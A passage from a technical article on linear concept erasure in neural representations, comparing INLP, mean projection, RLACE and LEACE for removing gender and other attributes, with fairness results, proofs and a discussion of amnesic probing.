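The second classifier predicted a person's profession from a short biography. De-Arteaga and colleagues had collected the data from the web: 393,423 biographies from 28 professions. The experiment compared three representations of each biography: word counts, the sum of its FastText word vectors, and BERT's vector for the whole text. INLP ran for 100 rounds on the word counts, 150 on the FastText sums and 300 on the BERT vectors, with each round's gender classifier trained within a single profession.

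| Measure | Word counts | FastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before INLP (%) | 78.2 | 78.1 | 80.9 |
| Accuracy after (%) | 80.1 | 73.0 | 75.2 |
| Gap before INLP | 0.203 | 0.184 | 0.184 |
| Gap after | 0.124 | 0.089 | 0.095 |
| Correlation of gap with share of women before INLP | 0.894 | 0.896 | 0.883 |
| The same correlation after | 0.670 | 0.425 | 0.470 |

With BERT, the gap fell by almost half and accuracy fell by 5.7 percentage points. De-Arteaga and colleagues had noticed that the more women there are in a profession, the greater women's advantage in being recognised as members of it. A recruiter using the classifier would therefore tend to reinforce existing imbalances. The last two rows concern this pattern. With word vectors, deleting all names and pronouns from the text had left a correlation of 0.71 between the proportion of women in a profession and their advantage.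 INLP lowered it to 0.425 without altering the text.

With word counts, the team could also see which words had changed most in importance. The top four were "ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her". Other words with no obvious connection to gender also ranked high, which may be due to accidental correlations in the data.

### Demographic parity and equal opportunity

Smaller gaps are good evidence that INLP can make a classifier fairer, but guarding does not guarantee it. In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018), a classifier satisfies demographic parity if its predictions are statistically independent of the protected attribute, so an employer's classifier would have to select the same share of men and women. Equal opportunity, the criterion of *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), instead compares people in the same true class and requires a true-positive-rate gap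 of zero. Withholding the protected attribute from a classifier is not enough, as the same paper explains, because other features often predict it. INLP also removes these indirect clues, but only to the extent that linear classifiers can use them.

Linear guarding does not ensure demographic parity. In the earlier example of 900 people in group A and 100 in group B, no classifier could predict the group more accurately than by always guessing A. Yet a classifier that selects everyone whose representation is 1 would select 5% of group A and 30% of group B. Requiring the groups to have equal means, as Belrose and colleagues do, doesn't ensure parity either. If every man scores 0 along some direction, while half the women score 1 and the other half −1, the means are equal, but a threshold of 0.5 selects half the women and no men.

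Equal opportunity can even conflict with guarding. A perfect classifier of professions recognises every male nurse and every female nurse, so its gap is zero. But a representation guarded for gender across the whole dataset may not support such a classifier, as the earlier example of nurses and surgeons shows. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* describes the criterion as easier to satisfy with more accurate classifiers, and counts this as an advantage. A projection that lowers accuracy may therefore make equal opportunity harder to achieve.

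Elazar and Goldberg argue that the notions coincide when the two classes are equally common, the two groups are equally common, and class is independent of group, as in their tweet data. This is right for demographic parity, since if a balanced attribute can't be guessed from the predictions better than chance, the predictions must be independent of it. Equal opportunity needs a further condition, because a gap between the groups among happy tweets could cancel an opposite gap among sad tweets. In Ravfogel and colleagues' balanced setting, the gap after INLP was still 0.16.

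Any such guarantee would also depend on the population. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no representation, unless it is the same for everyone, can ensure demographic parity for every classifier and every distribution of people. Any other representation must differ between some man and some woman, and in a population made up mostly of people like those two, a classifier could select one group and reject the other. Ravfogel and colleagues assume that new data resemble the training data and leave users to check the result.

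### Comparisons with other debiasing methods

In *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) compared INLP with adversarial training on the same collection of tweets. They trained on data with a ratio of 0.8 but tested on balanced data, where relying on dialect no longer helps. Their method trained several adversaries at once and penalised them for learning similar representations. They also measured how accurately a linear classifier could recover the dialect from the hidden layer and from the model's output, where chance is 50% for both.

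| Method | Accuracy (%) | True-positive-rate gap (points) | Dialect recovered from hidden layer (%) | Dialect recovered from output (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 71.6 | 31.8 | 85.6 | 70.1 |
| INLP | 68.5 | 25.1 | 66.6 | 66.2 |
| One adversary | 74.3 | 13.0 | 84.3 | 61.5 |
| Several diverse adversaries | 74.5 | 8.4 | 84.5 | 61.1 |

INLP hid the dialect best in the hidden layer but reduced the gap least of the three debiasing methods. Adversarial training left the dialect almost as easy to recover from that layer as before, yet made the model's predictions depend on it much less. The gap evidently depends on how the last layer uses the dialect information, and removing as much of that information as possible is not the most effective way to change its use. INLP's 66.6% also shows that its output was not linearly guarded on the test data. Unlike INLP, however, adversarial training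 needs layers that can be retrained.

In *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models*, Zhu, Stureborg and Fain (2023) found that INLP applied to BERT representations of the biographies reduced the gap from 15.65 to 12.11 points and overall accuracy from 79.89% to 78.14%. The true positive rate also fell for both genders, by 1.68 points for women and 1.93 for men, so some of the improvement in equality came from worse predictions for both groups. INLP widened the gap in 14% of the professions, compared with 39% for each of the three other methods. One of these, which enforces equal opportunity directly, reached a similar gap of 11.98 points but lowered accuracy by 7.08 points, about four times as much as INLP.

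Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, applied INLP to pre-trained language models without a particular main task. They collected Wikipedia sentences containing male words, female words or neither, and used INLP to remove the distinction. In BERT, this gave the best result of four methods on an association test for sentences, reducing the average effect size from 0.620 to 0.204, where 0 means no association. On CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to a nearly identical one without the stereotype, BERT's score improved from 57.25% to 51.15%, close to the ideal of 50%.

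When INLP was trained to remove race instead, BERT's average effect size rose slightly, from 0.620 to 0.639, and its CrowS-Pairs score worsened from 62.33% to 67.96%. Results for religion were mixed. Even the gains for gender are hard to interpret, because a model that chooses sentences at random would also score 50%. INLP also made the models worse at predicting text. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 4.5 to 6.2 for BERT and from 30.2 to 42.5 for GPT-2. But INLP hardly changed the models' average scores after further training on language tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Meade and colleagues judged Self-Debias the strongest method overall. It leaves the representations unchanged and reduces the probability of words that the model favours when prompted to discriminate.

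More recent evidence for gender is more favorable to INLP. In *GRADIEND*, Drechsel and Herbold (2025) ranked debiasing methods on seven models, including two three-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. INLP had the best rank score of any single method, averaged over two bias tests.

| Method | Average rank score for gender |
|---|---|
| GRADIEND with INLP | 0.88 |
| INLP | 0.67 |
| SentenceDebias (projection based on word pairs) | 0.60 |
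| GRADIEND alone | 0.46 |
| LEACE | 0.36 |
| RLACE | 0.31 |
| No debiasing | 0.17 |

GRADIEND, the authors' own method, changes the model's weights, so it can be combined with a projection. LEACE and RLACE are successors to INLP that try to remove a concept while changing the vectors less. Their low rankings seem to contradict Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), who write in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that LEACE has outperformed INLP. But the two comparisons may measure different things, because LEACE aims to stop linear prediction while disturbing the vectors as little as possible, whereas a bias test can also be affected by associations that INLP deletes in its many extra rounds. Rankings also don't show how large the differences are. For race, INLP made almost no difference, scoring 0.46 compared with 0.44 for the untreated models.

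The choice among INLP's successors sometimes has no effect on a classifier's predictions. Holsteg and colleagues prove that if two projections delete the same directions and differ only in the space they map onto, a last layer retrained without regularisation makes identical predictions after either one. The projections can have different effects if the last layer stays fixed, as it usually does in a large language model.

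### Projection in current language models

Researchers still debias models by editing directions in their representations, but INLP is now mainly a baseline or one component of a larger method. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) explain why INLP transfers poorly to models that generate text. INLP and similar methods were designed for word embeddings or for a single vector that summarises an input. A generative model has a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer, and labels for each token are often unavailable.

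Karvonen and Marks used a simpler method related to INLP to make models fairer in screening job candidates. When prompts included realistic details, such as a company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, despite instructions not to discriminate. The models favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. To find a race or gender direction, the researchers subtracted one group's average vector from the other's at each layer and rescaled the result. They then set every vector's component along this direction to the midpoint between the two groups.

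INLP would set the component to zero, which can change the vectors much more than setting it to the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the groups average 10 and 12 along a direction, setting the component to 11 changes a typical vector by 1, while setting it to zero changes it by 10 or more. In early tests, zeroing the directions left some models, including Gemma-3, unable to give valid answers. Using the midpoint reduced the bias to below 2.5% in every case and usually below 1%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than 0.5% for Gemma-2 and Mistral and by 1% to 3.7% for the Gemma-3 models. The directions came from a small synthetic dataset but also worked on real résumés, even when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network.

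INLP remains useful for finding directions in models that produce a single vector per input. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) uses INLP to find these directions in models that match images with text, and adds back a constant component after the projection. *IndicFairFace* (2026) removes signs of a person's home state from representations of Indian faces and limits the strength of the projection to avoid overcorrecting. *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters* (2026) applies INLP to language models that make recommendations. It first maps the vectors into a space where some non-linear patterns become linear, so INLP can remove them too.

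All these methods need labels, but companies often do not know their users' race or gender, or may not record it. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, replaced the labels with users' descriptions of themselves on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They encoded each description as a vector, found the directions in which the representations of users' answers varied most closely with these vectors, and projected out those directions. This often reduced bias at least as much as using explicit labels did when predicting how helpful an answer was.

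Much of the work on large language models now changes their training or weights instead. In *Acmite*, Lan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on to make a model's answers less sensitive to stereotypes inserted in the prompt. They compared it with three methods based on further training, one that edits weights and one that steers internal representations. On CrowS-Pairs, the add-on improved the gender score of Phi-4-mini from 59.06% to 55.63% and that of Qwen3-4B from 57.50% to 56.25%, while the steering method made both scores slightly worse.

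## Removing too little and removing too much

INLP can leave information about the concept in the vectors that other classifiers can still detect. It can also delete directions that have little to do with the concept, which damages whatever else the vectors encode. Both can happen at once. In three of the experiments below, the concept was still partly predictable even after INLP removed between 20 and 360 directions.

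### What non-linear classifiers can recover

Suppose the vectors for women are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those for men are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups have their mean at the origin, so they satisfy Belrose and colleagues' definition of linear guarding, which requires only equal means. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man, and a small neural network can learn this rule. This kind of information presumably explains how a network with one hidden layer recovered gender from word vectors with 85.0% accuracy after 35 rounds of INLP. More rounds are unlikely to help, because when Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the test after a single, better-chosen projection, the network's accuracy was slightly lower, at 81.6%.

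The problem is most serious when non-linear layers follow the projection, as they do almost everywhere inside a language model. Some researchers have tried to remove non-linear information with kernels, which map the vectors into a space where certain curved patterns become straight. But according to *LEACE*, removal fitted with one kernel does little to stop classifiers that use another. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every non-linear classifier without badly damaging the vectors, unless it uses detailed knowledge of how the data were generated. They suspect that erasing a concept is at least as hard as extracting it, and in the worst case a vector could contain the concept in encrypted form.

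### What a classifier's predictions can reveal

Placing the projection just before a network's last layer leaves no non-linear layers after it. The original argument for this placement was that a linear layer can't recover what linear classifiers can't find. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) found a gap in that argument. They asked whether someone who sees only the network's predictions, such as a list of predicted professions, could work out the concept from them.

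A representation is log-linearly guarded if the best log-linear model for predicting the concept from it improves on the loss of a constant prediction by less than some small amount ε. A log-linear model, the kind that logistic regression fits, computes a linear score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities.

Suppose the network has only two possible outputs, such as "hire" and "reject", and the gender classifier can output only two probabilities, δ and 1 − δ. Then the network's predictions provably reveal no more about gender than the guarded vectors do. The network outputs "hire" on one side of a threshold along some direction. If this output helped to guess gender, then predicting "woman" on one side and "man" on the other would itself be a useful linear classifier of gender, which guarding rules out.

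Without this assumption, the result can fail. In the earlier example, men and women have equal means, so ordinary logistic regression predicts gender from those vectors no better than a constant does. But the threshold selects half the women and no men, so everyone the network hires is a woman.

A second proof avoids the problem by measuring accuracy instead of loss. Suppose men and women are equally common and no linear classifier predicts gender with more than 50% + ε accuracy. If the network selects a share p of the women and q of the men, then guessing "woman" for everyone selected and "man" for everyone rejected is right with probability

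½ + (p − q)/2

This can't exceed ½ + ε, so p − q is at most 2ε, and the same holds with men and women swapped. For example, if the best linear classifier reaches 51%, the selection rates differ by at most two percentage points. The bound holds however unevenly men and women are spread over the main-task classes, as long as they are equally common overall.

The guarantee does not hold with more than two outputs. In the earlier example, the women are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the men are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If a network chooses among four professions with the weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), each profession gets the highest score in one quadrant. Each quadrant contains only women or only men, so the predicted profession reveals every person's gender. The four scores are linear in the vector, so no log-linear model could extract gender from them. Gender becomes available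 when the network picks the highest score, because that step is not linear. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell prove more generally that if flat boundaries divide the space into regions, and everyone within a region has the same value of the concept, a classifier with enough classes can reveal the concept almost completely.

They tested this on BERT vectors of the biographies, after removing gender with RLACE, a successor to INLP. Linear classifiers then predicted gender at most 2% better than guessing. For each of 15 pairs of professions, they trained an ordinary classifier to tell the two apart, and its predictions revealed far less about gender than the original vectors did. They also trained classifiers to choose whatever labels would best reveal gender. With two labels, some information about gender leaked because RLACE's protection did not carry over perfectly to new data. With 4 to 8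 labels, almost all of it leaked.

The labels in that last test did not stand for professions. The result therefore shows that a multiclass output can leak a guarded concept, but not how often a classifier trained only to predict professions would leak it. It still undermines the claim that applying INLP to the input of a classifier's last layer makes the classifier oblivious to gender. The biographies have 28 professions, well above the number of labels an adversary needed.

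### Correct and incorrect answers after 32 rounds

The vectors in those examples were at least approximately linearly guarded, but INLP sometimes fails to achieve this. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models encode the correctness of an answer. They fed the models a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. They trained linear probes on the vector at the last token to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, then tried to remove the distinction with INLP and with RLACE.

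The table gives each probe's AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. Chance is 0.5.

| Model | Before removal | After 32 rounds of INLP | After RLACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.51 |

INLP left a clear signal in the three larger models, although the RLACE results show that a linear projection could remove it. This may be because correct and incorrect answers differ mainly in their means, while INLP deletes the direction of a trained classifier. Within a space of two to eight dimensions, checking whether a vector lay closer to the average correct answer or the average incorrect one worked about as well as a trained probe, within 0.02 AUC. With at least 768 coordinates per vector and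 only 817 pairs of answers, the classifier's direction may depend heavily on chance patterns in the sample. The GPT-2 probe had an AUC of 1.00 on its training data.

Cho and colleagues report that removing the first INLP direction caused the largest single drop, and conclude that a few directions hold most of the signal. For GPT-2, however, this drop was only from 1.00 to 0.94 on the training data. If the final figure of 0.58 is comparable, the other 31 rounds account for most of the decline. Cho and colleagues also point out that removing one direction is in theory always enough to hide a two-valued concept from linear classifiers, however many dimensions encode it, so RLACE's success does not show that correctness occupies a single dimension.

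### Why equal means are enough

A theorem in *LEACE* explains why one direction is enough and identifies it. Let X be the representation and Z the concept, coded with one indicator per class that is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. The following conditions are equivalent:

- No linear predictor of Z from X has a lower average loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss.
- Every class has the same mean vector.
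- Every coordinate of X has zero covariance with every class indicator.

The first condition is the definition of linear guarding given earlier. Equal class means imply it by Jensen's inequality. For a convex loss, a predictor's average loss over a class is at least the loss at its average score for that class. A linear predictor's average score over a class is its score at the class mean. If the class means are all equal, the average scores all equal one score, and the predictor can do no better than a constant predictor that always outputs it.

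The converse can be shown with the loss used in logistic regression. With two classes, the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights, taken at the best constant prediction, is proportional to the difference between the class means. If the means differ, a small change in the weights along that difference lowers the loss, so the data were not guarded. The third condition restates the second, because the covariance between a coordinate and a class indicator is the share of examples in the class times the difference between the class's mean and the overall mean on that coordinate.

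It follows that a linear map P guards the data exactly when it sends the covariances to zero:

P Σ_XZ = 0

Σ_XZ contains the covariances between the coordinates of X and the class indicators. With two classes, its columns are all multiples of the difference between the class means. With k classes, they span at most k − 1 dimensions. Deleting these dimensions is sufficient for linear guarding.

The theorem also helps explain why INLP needs so many rounds. An orthogonal projection removes the mean difference completely only if that difference is a linear combination of the directions it deletes, and INLP's classifiers usually point in other directions. In the four-point example, the mean difference is along (1, 1), but INLP first removes (1, 0). It must also remove (0, 1) before its directions can combine to give (1, 1), and removing both deletes the whole plane.

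Equal class means limit how low a linear classifier's loss can be, but they don't strictly limit its accuracy. Suppose that along some direction, nine members of class A score 1 and a tenth scores −9, while all ten members of class B score 0. Both means are 0, so the data are linearly guarded by the definition above, but a threshold of ½ classifies 19 of the 20 correctly. Logistic regression would not confidently separate the classes at this threshold, because the loss on the outlier would be too large. Outliers are therefore worth checking for when using a method based on means.

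### Mean projection

Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed removing the mean difference before Belrose and colleagues proved that this is sufficient. Their method, mean projection, subtracts one class's mean from the other's and projects every vector orthogonally along this difference. It needs no classifier, training or stopping rule. For k classes, it takes k − 1 projections.

To address the weakness with outliers, they devised a second method that uses Tukey medians instead of means. The Tukey depth of a point is the smallest number of data points on either side of any flat boundary through it, counting points on the boundary. A Tukey median is a point of maximum depth. After projecting along the line between the two classes' medians, every linear classifier makes at least as many mistakes as the smaller of the two medians' depths. For 7,500 words per class and 300 dimensions, this guarantees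 only 25 mistakes in the worst case, but they prove that no single projection can guarantee many more for every dataset. Since Tukey medians take a great deal of computation in high dimensions, they recommend mean projection in practice.

They then repeated the original gender experiments on GloVe vectors. With two classes, one mean projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, while INLP needed 14 rounds to reach 50.5%. Mean projection also disturbed the vectors much less. Of the 120 nearest neighbours listed for 40 random words, mean projection changed 8 and INLP changed 43. Of the 66 listed for first names, mean projection changed 24 and INLP changed 56. After INLP, most of the names' new neighbours were not names with a regular spelling.

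The results were closer on the biographies, where Haghighatkhah and colleagues compared 28 mean projections, one for each profession, with 100 to 300 rounds of INLP.

| Representation | Accuracy, INLP (%) | Accuracy, mean projection (%) | Gap reduced by, INLP (%) | Gap reduced by, mean projection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 77.1 | 76.7 | 35 | 99.4 |
| FastText | 73.6 | 75.6 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
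| BERT | 74.7 | 75.2 | 64.3 | 52.2 |

With BERT, INLP's extra rounds reduced the true-positive-rate gap further but lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. For the other two representations, mean projection reduced the gap more than INLP while removing far fewer directions.

### Random directions and the later rounds of INLP

INLP had one apparent advantage over mean projection. It improved the word vectors' agreement with human similarity ratings on SimLex-999, whereas mean projection hardly changed it. To check whether removing gender caused the improvement, as the original explanation supposed, Haghighatkhah and colleagues tracked the correlation with those ratings after every round.

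The linear classifier's accuracy was already close to chance by the eighth round. Most of the improvement in similarity came between the eighth and fourteenth rounds, when there was almost no linear gender information left to remove. The researchers then replaced the later rounds with projections along random directions, favoring directions in which the vectors vary a lot, and averaged the results over 500 runs.

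| Treatment | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| None | 0.373 |
| 35 random directions | 0.447 |
| Mean projection, then 34 random directions | 0.478 |
| 8 rounds of INLP, then 27 random directions | 0.486 |
| 35 rounds of INLP | 0.489 |

Removing random directions reproduced nearly all of the gain, so gender can't explain most of it. These particular vectors seem to improve whichever dimensions are deleted. Removing gender first did contribute a small part of the gain, since removing 35 random directions alone reached only 0.447.

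The word-association tests followed a similar pattern. INLP took two to four rounds to reduce the association between gendered names and stereotyped words to about the level that mean projection reached in one step. The scores then rose before falling sharply between rounds 20 and 25. In the science and art test, INLP finished at −0.310, an association in the opposite direction, compared with 0.110 for mean projection. Removing random directions after mean projection gave averages close to zero or slightly above it. Removing only random directions mostly made the associations slightly stronger, so the first, targeted removal was necessary.

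When INLP eliminated the significant associations between names and careers in the original experiments, part of the effect came from a general loss of dimensions. This may not matter to someone debiasing a model, but it matters a great deal to someone who removes a concept to learn what it does, because the change in the model's behaviour may then have nothing to do with the concept.

### RLACE

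Mean projection came from geometry, but according to Ravfogel, RLACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure) began as an effort to prove that INLP is optimal. That turned out to be false for classification. INLP assumes that the direction that predicts a concept best is also the one whose removal hurts prediction most. The four points are a counterexample. The direction (1, 0) classifies all of them correctly, but after its removal a classifier can still reach 75% accuracy, while removing (1, 1) leaves nothing for a classifier to use. Ravfogel adds that INLP needs many rounds even on its own training data, so the cause is not simply a failure to generalise.

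In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel and colleagues therefore optimise the projection directly. The game between a projection and a predictor that they set up is

max over P, min over θ of Σ ℓ(yₙ, g(θ · Pxₙ))

Here xₙ is a vector, yₙ its label, θ the predictor's weights, g a function that turns a score into a prediction, and ℓ the loss. P ranges over all orthogonal projections that delete a fixed number of directions. The projection is chosen first, and the predictor's weights are then optimized for the projected vectors. This order matters, and a later version of the paper corrected an earlier claim that it made no difference.

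For squared loss and a single direction, the game has an exact solution:

P = I − ccᵀ / (c · c)

where c is the covariance between the vectors and the label. With two classes, c points along the difference between the means, so this is the same as mean projection. After it, the best predictor has all its weights at zero.

The paper has no such formula for logistic regression, and solving games of this kind is computationally intractable in general. One difficulty is that the set of projection matrices is not convex, because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. RLACE therefore searches a larger, convex set that also contains matrices that shrink some directions without removing them. It repeatedly improves the predictor, changes P to make the predictor worse, and brings P back into the set. The procedure is not guaranteed to converge, but it worked well in the paper's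 experiments.

The equal-means theorem has since made much of this search unnecessary for exact guarding. A predictor with a constant term can always output the same prediction for every vector, so no projection can raise its minimum loss above that of the best constant prediction. Removing the difference between the class means is enough to reach this limit for every convex loss, including logistic loss.

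### LEACE

Mean projection removes the right direction, but it isn't the smallest change that guards the data. The condition P Σ_XZ = 0 specifies which direction P must delete and leaves open where the remaining vectors end up. An orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest place on a given line or plane, but a different line or plane might be nearer to the data as a whole. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) chooses the map that minimises the mean squared distance between the old and new vectors, among all those that guard the data. The formula in *LEACE* is

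r(x) = x − W⁺ Q W (x − μ)

where μ is the mean of all the vectors. W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction with no correlation between coordinates. Q is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of WΣ_XZ, the directions that covary with the concept after whitening. W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W and undoes the whitening. LEACE thus centres and whitens a vector, picks out the part that covaries with the concept, converts this part back to the original scale and subtracts it. The same formula minimises the distance however one weights the different directions in measuring it, so the user doesn't have to choose a particular measure.

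With two classes, the formula becomes simpler and the relation to the other methods is easy to see. Let δ be the difference between the class means, and let w be the weight vector of the linear regression that predicts the class. If the data have mean zero, then:

One round of INLP: x − ((w · x) / (w · w)) w

Mean projection: x − ((δ · x) / (δ · δ)) δ

LEACE: x − ((w · x) / (w · δ)) δ

INLP and LEACE both move every vector to where the regression's score is zero, and both use that score to set how far each vector moves. INLP moves the vector along w, which is the shortest path but generally leaves the class means apart. LEACE moves it at a slant, along δ, which makes the class means coincide. This is called an oblique projection.

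### The four points under each method

In the four-point example, the class means are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so δ is along (1, 1). The first coordinate gives the class exactly, so the regression uses only that coordinate and w is along (1, 0). LEACE therefore subtracts x times (1, 1) from each point (x, y), which maps it to (0, y − x).

| Point | Class | After INLP | After mean projection | After LEACE |
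|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | A | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) | (0, 2) |
| (1, −1) | A | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | (0, −2) |
| (−1, 1) | B | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) | (0, 2) |
| (−1, −3) | B | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | (0, −2) |
| Mean squared displacement | | 6 | 4 | 2 |

INLP takes two rounds and erases all differences among the points. Mean projection and LEACE each take one step and keep the two members of each class distinct. In this example, they also place one member of each class at each of two positions, so even a non-linear classifier cannot tell the classes apart, though neither method guarantees this in general.

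Mean projection and LEACE preserve the same information, the value of y − x, so a layer retrained without regularisation would do equally well after either. They differ in how far they move the points. Mean projection leaves (1, −1) and (−1, 1) in place but moves the other two points a long way. LEACE shifts every point of class A by (−1, −1) and every point of class B by (1, 1), which brings each class mean to the origin. No method, even one that used the labels, could guard these points with a smaller mean squared displacement, because both class means must move to the same position.

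Oblique projections can lengthen vectors, which orthogonal projections never do. When Belrose and colleagues first applied LEACE at every layer of language models, the vectors in some models grew without limit and the computation failed. They solved this by mixing LEACE with an orthogonal projection that also removes the covariances, in a proportion that keeps the total variance from rising. Any such mixture still guards the data, because both maps send Σ_XZ to zero.

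### LEACE and INLP on real representations

Belrose and colleagues compared how well the methods removed gender from BERT's vectors for the biographies. They plotted a gender classifier's accuracy against the distance each method moved the vectors. INLP and RLACE deleted between 1 and 100 directions, while LEACE deleted one. Only LEACE brought accuracy down to chance with a small change to the vectors, although RLACE came close.

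LEACE reduced accuracy in predicting professions from 79.3% to 77.3% and the true-positive-rate gap from 0.198 to 0.084. In the original experiment, INLP reduced the gap to a similar 0.095 but lowered accuracy by 5.7 points, though the two set-ups were not identical. When Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier on the LEACE-treated vectors, accuracy rose only to 78.1%, while the gap rose to 0.158. One likely reason is that LEACE equalised the average vectors of men and women across the whole dataset, not within each profession, whereas the gap is measured between men and women in the same profession. The original INLP experiments addressed this by training each gender classifier on a single profession.

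The contrast was greater for part of speech, which has 18 classes. In BERT, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, and a classifier still predicted part of speech better than guessing the majority class. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, one fewer than the number of classes, as the theorem requires. In amnesic probing, researchers interpret the change in a model's behaviour after a removal, but deleting almost half of a representation may change behaviour for many reasons besides the loss of part-of-speech information.

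LEACE's guarantee is exact only for the data used to compute the means and covariances. In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, Razdan and Balamurugan (2026) measured how well it holds on new examples, using three language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and seven traits such as sycophancy and humour. For each trait, they collected the models' internal vectors under instructions to show the trait or to do the opposite. They fitted the removal on 120 vectors, trained a new probe on another 40 and tested it on a further 40, with no questions shared between the three sets. They scored the probe by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for the two classes.

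| Treatment | Directions removed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.893 |
| LEACE | 1 | 0.663 |
| One random direction | 1 | 0.893 |
| INLP | 20 | 0.669 |
| Random directions | 20 | 0.891 |

LEACE removed as much with one direction as INLP did with twenty. Removing random directions had almost no effect, so the reductions were due to the choice of directions. Neither LEACE nor INLP came near 0.5, which is unsurprising because the means of vectors with more than a thousand coordinates had to be estimated from 120 examples. A user who needs protection on new data therefore has to test the projection on new data, whichever method produced it.

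### Losing other concepts along with the target

Removing a concept can also remove useful information, even when the vectors change as little as possible. LEACE minimises the total distance the vectors move, but it does not specifically preserve any other property. If women are more common among nurses than among surgeons, the direction between the average vectors for men and women also partly separates nurses from surgeons, and LEACE has to delete that direction to remove gender.

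Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure this kind of interference. They score a concept by how much a probe improves on a constant prediction, remove a different concept with LEACE, and compute the share of the first concept's score that is lost. If removing gender lowers the score for profession from 0.8 to 0.2, the interference is 75%. They then transform the vectors to reduce the interference between the unwanted concept and the main task. Adding this step before existing removal methods raised accuracy in the group with the worst predictions by 21.89 percentage points on average, and left about as much of the unwanted concept detectable as without it. SPLINCE, by Holstege and colleagues, instead adds a condition to LEACE that preserves the covariance between the vectors and the main task.

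## Whether a model uses what its representations encode

A representation can contain information that the model never uses. Later layers use only some directions of the vectors they receive, and a probe can use others. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example, in which a vector stores the same two-valued concept twice, as (y, y). If the rest of the model uses only the second coordinate, a probe can still predict the concept perfectly from the first. Deleting the first coordinate changes no predictions because the model uses the second copy, but a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model ignores the concept.

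Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, found a gap of this kind in the language model Llama-2-7B. They fitted linear regressions to predict a person's birth year from the model's vector for the end of the person's name. To test whether the model used a regression's direction, they replaced the vector's component along it with the component from another person's vector, and checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth moved towards the second person's. Ordinary least squares predicted birth years well on the data it was fitted to, with a squared error of 0.07, where guessing the average would give 1. But swapping the component along its direction had no more effect than doing nothing. A regression with a penalty on large weights predicted less well, with an error of 0.25, but swapping along its direction roughly halved the squared error between the model's prediction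 and the second person's decade.

Emneby and colleagues trace the difference to directions in which the vectors hardly vary. Along each principal component, the regression's weight is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the component's covariance with the target, σ² its variance, λ the strength of the penalty and n the number of examples. Without a penalty, a tiny chance covariance divided by an even tinier variance gives a huge weight. INLP's classifiers can pick up directions like these too, especially in late rounds, when little real signal remains.

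Whether a model uses the information it encodes can also vary by layer. A linear probe can detect whether a word is inside a relative clause with over 90% accuracy at every contextual layer of BERT, but *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) reports that this information affected BERT's predictions only in the middle layers. Researchers therefore usually follow a probe with an intervention, as the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) notes.

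### The argument behind amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues proposed amnesic probing as an intervention of this kind. They remove a concept from the representations, let the model complete its computation with the changed vectors, and measure how its predictions change. The argument runs as follows:

1. The intervention removes the concept from the representation.
2. It removes nothing else that matters to the prediction.
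3. The model's predictions get worse.
4. Therefore the model was using the concept.

Elazar and colleagues call the first condition completeness and the second selectivity. Selectivity matters when predictions get worse, because a researcher has to show that the loss of other information did not cause the decline. Completeness matters less in that case, since removing even part of the concept was enough to do damage. It becomes essential when predictions stay the same, because the model may still be using what the intervention missed. Measuring how much a model relies on a concept requires both.

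The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds the precondition that a probe can decode the concept. Elazar and colleagues likewise treat an ordinary probe as the first step. If the probe does no better than guessing, INLP has no direction to remove.

### Removing grammar from BERT

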